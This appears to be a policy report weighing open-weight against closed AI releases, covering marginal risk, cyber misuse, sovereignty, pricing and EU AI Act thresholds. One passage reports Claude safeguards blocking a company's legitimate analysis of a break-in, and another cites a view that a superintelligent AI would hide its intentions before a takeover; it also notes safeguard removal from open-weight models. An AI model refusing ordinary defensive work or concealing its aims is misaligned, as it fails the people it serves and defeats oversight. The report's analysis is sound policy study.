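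The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more persistently, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so the rise does not mean that AI has made new kinds of attack possible. Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI is replacing older methods in some attacks, or if the increase became clear only in November.

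Very different kinds of evidence therefore lie behind the main risks:

| Risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People remove an open-weight model's safeguards | Measured, with thousands of altered models in circulation |
| People bypass a closed model's safeguards | Measured in tests |
| Open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks | Measured in simulations, and reported in real attacks without a count |
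| Criminals buy resold access to closed models | Reported by the NCSC without a count |
| Closed models cause accidents inside the developer | Several disclosed cases, and an unknown number undisclosed |
| A shutdown cuts off many customers at once | One prominent case |
| Thieves take a closed model's weights | Argued |
| A particular release increases total harm | Argued |

Whether to restrict a release should depend on the last row. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to respond as the models improved. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites that finding. Since 2024, the evidence on what open-weight models can do has become much stronger, but the evidence on how much extra harm they cause has improved far less, partly because the people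 doing the harm run the models in private.

### Marginal risk and the time a delay buys

Marginal risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, can be written as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Suppose attackers using older open-weight models and resold accounts cause $100 million of damage a month, and publishing a new model would raise that to $130 million. (These figures are invented.) The marginal risk of publishing is the extra $30 million a month. It excludes the damage attackers were already doing, but it isn't zero just because they already had such tools.

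Now suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model in six months. Attackers will then have such a model whatever the first developer does, so withholding the first model prevents at most six months of extra damage, or $180 million. It prevents less if the other developer publishes early, or if attackers can buy enough access to closed models in the meantime.

But the benefit of a delay can outlast it. If defenders use the six months to repair their systems, the rival's model may do less damage when it arrives. If the repairs save $20 million a month over the following year, that adds $240 million, more than the delay saved directly. So the case for withholding a model depends heavily on how defenders use the time.

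Defenders can do quite a lot about cyberattacks. Through their Glasswing and Daybreak programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models to find flaws in major open-source software. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Ordinary organisations can install those updates quickly and take systems offline if they don't need internet access. The NCSC repeated that advice on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

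Defenders' tools also improve during the delay. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, which would give about 1.7-fold growth over the same period. At either rate, defenders with access to the best closed models should have noticeably better tools than attackers who download the delayed model.

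But many defenders don't have that access. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says the developers of the most cyber-capable American models admit only a few hundred approved organisations, and can't predict who will be attacked next when they choose them. Everyone else has to wait for those organisations to produce fixes, and then install them. For a small company that never updates its software, six more months may make no difference.

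Restrictions could also increase the harm that occurs without the release. Gomes argues that people who lose access to a model will turn to less visible channels and foreign providers, where nobody can supervise them. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade technology restrictions in general, but not that attackers denied one open-weight model find an equally good substitute.

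### When the six-month argument fails

The argument assumes that the rival will publish regardless. But two laboratories could each publish a dangerous model because each expects the other to, even though both might have held back if they had been confident that the other would. Publication can also bring the next release forward, because other developers can study the published model and build on it. An international agreement could change the rival's plans. If every laboratory close to being able to build such a model agreed to wait, the delay would last until the first capable developer outside the agreement published.

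The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small marginal risks can add up over a long series of releases. If each of ten releases increases expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, each looks tolerable compared with what is already available, but together they increase it by 63 per cent. A regulator that compared each new model only with the last one would approve all ten. It could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point.

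The argument is weakest when defence takes much longer than the delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that this could happen in biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines showed. Six months would then be too short to prepare. A delay could still be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough, but a delay by one developer would not solve the problem. Amodei says testing should settle whether the worry is justified, and he has not shown that any current open-weight model can do this.

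*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a more relaxed view of most misuse. Its author thinks governments will act after the first serious AI-assisted crimes, and that those crimes, though damaging, would leave society intact. The author therefore supports restricting a release in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. This includes the risk of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

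He puts hacking outside that category and, less confidently, bioterrorism too. Most bioterrorists have killed nobody, and AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so governments should get a warning. The main weakness, which he concedes, is that bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack in the period when a warning would still help. The argument also depends on governments being able to act on a warning. They could stop further releases but could not recall the model that had caused the first disaster.

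### Whether openness improves security

The July letter makes the opposite case, that open weights may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that weaknesses will be found and fixed sooner in a model that many people can examine.

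The best evidence for the first claim comes from the Hugging Face break-in. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

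This is one incident, but it shows a drawback of strict safeguards that tests of attacking ability don't measure. It doesn't prove that defenders need open weights, because closed developers could relax their safeguards for verified defenders, as they already do for some. That would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had been approved before the attack or could have got approval within hours.

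The claim about public scrutiny relies on a comparison with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report mistakes. The comparison holds in part, since AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* also lists easier safety research as a benefit. But people learn far less from reading a model's weights than from reading a program's code, and finding a flaw doesn't remove it from copies already in use. Scrutiny also helps attackers. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software because the code is accessible.

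Amodei disputes the letter more directly. He agrees that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he doesn't accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, took a similar view of the short term, arguing that AI was likely to help attackers more because defenders could not yet rely on automated systems to the same extent.

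Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight ones. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips or rent out the computers that open-weight models run on. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, also signed it, days after Axios had reported it siding with Anthropic. These motives don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to give more weight to the government tests than to either side's confidence.

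Current evidence supports the letter's claim that open-weight models can help defenders, but the letter hasn't shown that they help defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more may well differ between cyberattacks, where defenders can issue a fix within days, and biology, where they can't.

The two sides are closer on policy than their dispute suggests, since both oppose a ban on open-weight models. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it when the harm appears. If the same rule applied to open-weight models, regulators could act only after the most effective remedy was no longer available.

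## Who gains access under each kind of release

Restricting open weights would also affect the many people who don't want to misuse them. Governments, companies and researchers can keep a downloaded model, change it and run it without anyone's permission. Closed models give many of the same people easier access to stronger systems, but the developer or its government can change the terms. Countries that make no leading models have the most reason to care about this difference, and a global agreement would need many of them to join.

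### What users gain from having the weights

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight model to owning. A hospital with its own copy of a model can use it on patient records without sending them to another company. The July letter from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 others says organisations can also keep the knowledge they build up around a model, because they aren't locked into one supplier. Reflection signed the letter and profits if customers agree with it.

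A company that sells a closed model has little reason to spend money on a small language with few paying customers. If a model's weights are open, users such as a university can fine-tune it on local texts themselves. Some closed developers also allow fine-tuning, but the customised version stays on their machines.

Many governments already build on open weights that others have published. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects, counts 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 are language models. Of the 40 language models with a disclosed method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half rely at least partly on existing weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models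 deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models, which protects them against losing either supplier.

Researchers with open weights can repeat an experiment on the identical model years later, which they can't count on with a closed model. Kostanyan's complaint that closed developers write their own safety tests and grade their own work overstates the problem, since AISI and CAISI also test closed models. But outside testers depend on continued access. *Locked in*, an article on digital sovereignty by the British think tank IPPR, says the US government has asked laboratories to hold back new models from AISI.

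### Prices and market share

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.96 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper has an interest in making Chinese products look good, but it took both figures from the companies' published prices.

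Large open-weight models are not always the better value. A fivefold difference in price per token may not mean a fivefold saving, because a weaker model may need more tokens or attempts to finish a job. In AISI's simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro was very cheap to run but did not get as far as an older closed model. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that Kimi K3 will usually lose to the best closed models at its price.

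Competition between hosts helps keep prices down. Several cloud companies can offer the same open-weight model if its licence allows, so a customer can switch hosts if one raises its price. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, cited lower costs when it asked Congress in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

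Figures on market share seem to conflict. Kostanyan cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American businesses' API use in finished products. Wing, another venture investor, reports in *Kimi* (2026) that American laboratories' share of tokens fell from about 70 to about 30 per cent in a year on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

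Both figures could be right. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens rather than spending also gives cheap models a larger share. Menlo's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it measures API use and so misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and models from American developers 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new modified models there were based on Chinese ones. These figures are more than a year old, and one download may serve many people or none. But they show that developers who modify models often chose Chinese ones well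 before Kimi K3.

### What a download leaves out

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few users own. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights.

Suppose the chips, electricity and staff needed to run a large open-weight model cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure). Ignoring input charges, the buyer would have to use 25 billion output tokens a year to break even against a closed model at $20 per million, and about 126 billion against a hosted open-weight model at $3.96 per million. Most organisations would use far less than that, so renting from a host is usually the cheapest way to use a large open-weight model. They would lose some of the privacy of running it themselves, but they could still move to another host.

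Publishing the weights also lets other companies supply the computing power the developer lacks. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that open weights would let Moonshot use capacity others had built.

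For many users, closed access is more practical. A small clinic can start using an app or an API the same day, pay only for what it uses and get improvements without installing anything, while the provider handles security and maintenance. A clinic with no engineers would get little from a 1.4-terabyte file of model weights. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at Ai2, concedes that open models spread through the economy more slowly than closed laboratories' products because businesses have to adapt them to their own work.

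Having the weights doesn't let a country make the next model either. Without the training data and code, it can modify the model but cannot repeat its training. Sharma thinks dependence on China begins here, because users must return to the same supplier for each new version. The supplier can then earn money even though the model is free. Alibaba, for example, uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

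A "sovereign" AI system can depend heavily on one foreign country. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's earlier sales of cheap telecoms equipment. The United States has approved $4.98 billion in costs for removing Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the work is unfinished. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europe that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace one dependency with another.

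The two dependencies are not equally urgent, though. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its existing users would keep a working model that slowly became outdated. If an American developer cut off its API, its customers would lose access immediately. Sharma accepts that dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. The dependence would deepen if local engineers, software and chips all came to rely on one Chinese family of models.

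### Whether free models reduce the money for research

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, raised a different objection after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress by discouraging investment in the most advanced models. He also warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, though Lambert describes Ball as personally supportive of open ones.

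The argument about investment depends on profit margins. Wing estimates that closed laboratories keep more than $80 of every $100 in API revenue after paying the direct costs of the service, while companies serving open-weight models keep about $40 to $45. If free competitors forced closed laboratories down to the lower margin, they would have roughly half as much left from each sale to spend on research. Investors would also expect smaller profits and might invest less.

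Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that this is ordinary competition, in which customers will leave the best closed models only if the extra ability isn't worth the extra money. Stout points to Linux, a free operating system that reproduces many functions of Windows and macOS. It didn't end investment in software, because companies made money from products built on top of it.

This reply is weaker if the free model is partly a copy. Customers might prefer a cheap imitation even though nobody could have made it without the expensive original. The developer of the original would then have less money to build the next one. Patents address much the same problem. The strength of Ball's argument therefore depends partly on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot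 built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Lambert judges from the model's quality that distillation contributed relatively little. Stout argues that, in any case, closed developers should address unauthorised distillation by policing their own APIs.

Lambert accepts Ball's argument that open weights slow investment, but he welcomes the result. He thinks slower investment would give society more time to deal with new abilities and leave less power concentrated in a few laboratories. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies. Governments that want faster progress and those that want slower progress could therefore agree on how open weights affect investment and still disagree about whether to restrict them.

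The talk of communism is much weaker, because private companies already supply open-weight models and nothing in the economics requires the state to take over. Stout thinks a more plausible trade complaint is that China may be selling below cost to damage American competitors. But he doubts that a laboratory giving away its models could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. Sharma's account suggests that it may not need to raise prices, because it can earn the money from cloud services and paid access.

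### Bans on Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models can look like restrictions on open weights, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A rule is based on origin rather than openness if it covers closed Chinese models but not American open-weight ones.

By that test, the US order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products is based on origin. The government issued the order in the summer and published the notice on 20 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice as also covering outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the order names only DeepSeek, so it does not stop agencies from using American open-weight models or other Chinese ones.

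The US government's stated worries about DeepSeek apply to some forms of access much more than others. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the main worry as DeepSeek's use of servers in China, where the authorities have broad legal powers to access company data. The government's notice also raises the possibility that the models contain malware or other weaknesses.

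| Worry | DeepSeek's own service | Downloaded copy on American servers | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches servers in China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it there | Not in normal use |
| The developer collects users' personal information | Yes | No | Possible |
| The model contains hidden weaknesses | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The worries about data are strongest when DeepSeek runs the model itself and sells access, as a closed developer would. An agency could avoid most of them by downloading the weights and running the model on its own computers. A downloaded copy could still have hidden weaknesses, which are hard to rule out without the training data. The same is true of a closed model, whose customers cannot inspect the weights at all. Even so, a country may reasonably trust a supplier under its own laws more than one under a rival's.

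So far, these bans have mostly not restricted the private market. Sharma says every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, including a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Global Times reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The best American open-weight model lags further behind the closed models than the best Chinese one does, so users who want open weights would give up some capability by avoiding Chinese models altogether.

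An agreement could let governments choose their own suppliers and still apply the same safety rules to every developer. The agreement would be harder to defend as neutral if it let a government fail a model on safety grounds merely because the model came from China.

### What middle powers stand to lose

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with some economic weight, cannot individually match the United States or China in AI but can together preserve some technological choice. Open weights give them a fallback if a foreign company or government cuts off their access to closed models.

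Foreign governments can lose access to a closed model quickly, as happened when a US export-control order took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", but Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and its withdrawal to 30 June.

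Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a hasty response to an alleged way around the models' safeguards, and thinks Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its AI system for 18 days has the same problem whatever the reason. Reiners also reports that the EU asked for guaranteed access to American models when it joined a US-led supply-chain alliance, and didn't get it.

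Suppose an agreement stopped developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models but didn't guarantee anyone access to closed ones. A middle power could keep the weights it had already downloaded but would get no new ones at that level. It would have to buy access to the best models from a few foreign companies, with less bargaining power over price and no replacement if a government cut off that access. It would face less risk from misuse, but it would get much of that benefit without joining, as long as other countries complied. It would therefore have good reasons not to sign.

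How much a middle power would lose without access depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheaper options such as open-source models. If the gap is small, open-weight models can do most of the same work, and an end to future releases would be a large loss. If the gap is large, open-weight models are a poor substitute, so being cut off from closed models would do more damage. Middle powers would want guaranteed access in either case.

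The United States could offer assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, identifies several obstacles to such a bargain. Many governments don't regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and countries that have nothing it wants would have little bargaining power. Many governments also care more about jobs and economic dependence than about catastrophic risks. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI alone would not be enough, because the US government showed in June that it can override such a promise.

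Some Europeans oppose trading Europe's industrial strengths for access to American models. The economist Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that such a deal would only deepen Europe's dependence. Governments that share this view might refuse limits on open weights even if Washington offered to guarantee access.

Middle powers could become more willing to accept limits if open-weight models caused serious harm on their own territory. Stanford FSI says a cyberattack that disabled critical infrastructure might shift their attention towards shared safety. They also cannot count on China to keep publishing weights. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes draft Chinese controls as a possible move away from openness. A middle power that gave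 up nothing in an agreement could still lose access to new open-weight models, so it has a reason to seek assurances from Beijing as well as Washington.

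## Deciding which models a rule covers

What a country gives up by joining an agreement depends first on which models the agreement covers. Drafters can select models by the amount of computing used to train them, their capabilities, their number of users, the developer's income, or their licence. Only the licence test is explicitly about openness, but the other tests also tend to cover one kind of developer more often than the other.

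| Test | Who it tends to catch | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers who train very large models from scratch | Efficient or distilled models can do similar work with less training |
| Measured capability | Closed developers first | They usually reach each level of ability some months earlier |
| Number of users | Closed developers | They can count accounts, but nobody can count the people running downloaded copies |
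| Developer's revenue | Closed developers and large conglomerates | A laboratory that gives its weights away earns less from each model |
| Type of licence | Whichever kind the drafters name | The developer chooses the licence, so it can also choose its category |

Amazon and Alibaba are exceptions because they publish weights but would exceed almost any revenue limit through their other businesses. The EU's AI Act, the fullest example of such a rule, combines several of these tests.

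### The EU's compute thresholds

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer that puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides which models count as general-purpose. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind the courts.

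A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that many operations to train a model with one billion parameters. A model that only transcribes speech would not count, however much computing its training took.

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, on models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the deadline can fall before training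 ends.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out, so a closed developer can't avoid the category by pointing to its filters. This part of the test therefore treats open-weight and closed models equally.

The Commission also treats a model as reaching the EU market when it first becomes available there by any route, including an API or a download. If Moonshot offered a model to Europeans through its API and published the weights later, Moonshot's duties would start when the model became available through the API.

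### Working out the compute

A common estimate of training compute is:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to change the parameters.

The Commission gives this formula for some "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many large models are instead "sparse", and send each token through only some of their parameters. For those, the Commission's more general method of counting the operations performed applies, so *P* is roughly the number of parameters used per token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

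*C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴*

That is 48 per cent of the threshold. The Commission allows estimates a 30 per cent margin of error, and even 30 per cent more would leave this model below the threshold. But if the model had a trillion parameters in total and its developer used that number by mistake, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, twelve times the threshold.

The total also includes later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data. The developer in the example could train on about 22 trillion more tokens before crossing the threshold, so ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to push the total past it. An efficient sparse model can therefore be large and capable without meeting the presumption.

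Distillation lowers the count further. The Commission does not count the computing used to train the "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. It does count the computing used to generate those outputs if they aren't public, including any that the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used. Suppose a parent uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a student that uses 40 billion. (All the figures here are invented.)

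| Model | What counts | Operations | Against the 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient sparse model | Training on 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | About half |
| Large parent model | Training on 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost five times over |
| Student distilled from the parent | Generating 2 trillion tokens, then training on them | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | About a fifth |

The student would probably be weaker than its parent, but it could still inherit abilities that regulators worry about. If the student's developer had started from the parent's weights, it would have had to count the parent's training compute as well. A developer that distils a rival's closed model through an API doesn't know how large the parent is, so it can only guess how much compute was used to generate the outputs.

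The compute test favours any developer that gets more ability out of less training, whether or not it releases its weights, since closed developers also build efficient and distilled models. Developers short of chips have the strongest reason to build such models, and these developers include some of the leading Chinese open-weight laboratories.

Under the Act, the Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII. In principle, a model also enters the category as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the provider of a newly trained model currently has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses the compute line, so the Commission may have to find an efficient model itself. The annex's criteria include the number of registered users, which would understate the reach of a model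 that people can download without registering.

### When the thresholds go out of date

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU's 10²⁵ threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The Commission had not committed to updating it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

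As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are far from the most advanced, while missing highly advanced models that were trained with less compute. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. France and Germany's proposal would help Mistral whether it published a model or kept it closed, but it would also exempt foreign models that regulators might want to examine.

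Measuring capability directly avoids this problem but creates another one for open-weight models. The Commission says "the most advanced models" doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Because of the capability lag, a dangerous ability may no longer be among the most advanced by the time an open-weight model gains it. Publishing that model would still make the ability impossible to recall for the first time. A fixed capability level, such as being able to break into a defended company network, would cover both kinds of model at the same point. Regulators would then need to raise the level only when defences improved, not whenever a better model appeared.

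### The relief for free and open-source models

Below the systemic-risk line, the Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from three duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
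| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

The relief for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk, whose providers must meet every obligation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

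To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission doesn't ask for an account of the training data.

A licence doesn't count as open if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Moonshot's terms for large hosting companies would probably disqualify its licence. A developer may still forbid specific dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. The developer may also verify people before they download the model, so a gated release can count as open.

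Making money from the model does not always rule out the relief either. A developer can sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free one. But it can't claim the relief for a model that people can reach only through its own paid website, so a developer that sold API access before publishing the weights could not qualify until it published them.

### Developers who modify a model

People have fine-tuned many thousands of open-weight models, and most of those people could not handle a full set of legal duties. The Commission therefore treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks for a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The Commission accepts that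 few modifications currently reach this level. A new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification.

This protects small developers, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone can remove a model's trained-in safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, far below one third. The Commission could still argue that removing them significantly changed the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only a guide. It would then have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or outside Europe.

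Under the rule, the developer of a closed model is more likely than an open-weight developer to remain responsible for a version that a customer fine-tunes through an API. The closed model's developer keeps control of the weights, which the Commission says may help decide who made the modification.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese laboratory was on the list, and PPC Land reported that Meta, then the most prominent American publisher of open weights, would not sign.

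The early signatories among the leading developers were therefore mostly closed, with Mistral the main exception. The code's text doesn't obviously explain why. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards and clear documentation. Companies that publish weights may have had other reasons not to sign.

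A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing gives only limited legal protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only official EU technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that none yet exists for general-purpose models. It adds that the EU has since removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone.

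### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The summary mentions no change to the compute line, and Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July, still give it as 10²⁵.

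Two of the changes affect open-weight and closed models differently. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which covers most closed developers' own chatbots. When another company builds a product on downloaded weights, the AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority will often supervise the product.

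The other change bans placing AI systems on the market if they generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, including systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, "such as open-source releases". The explanation isn't binding by itself, but it gives treaty drafters an example of a rule with one aim and different expectations for each kind of release.

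The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a small laboratory that gives its models away, that could be much more than 3 per cent of its income.

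The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act.

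In September, a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That power is far more effective against closed models, because a recall order can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

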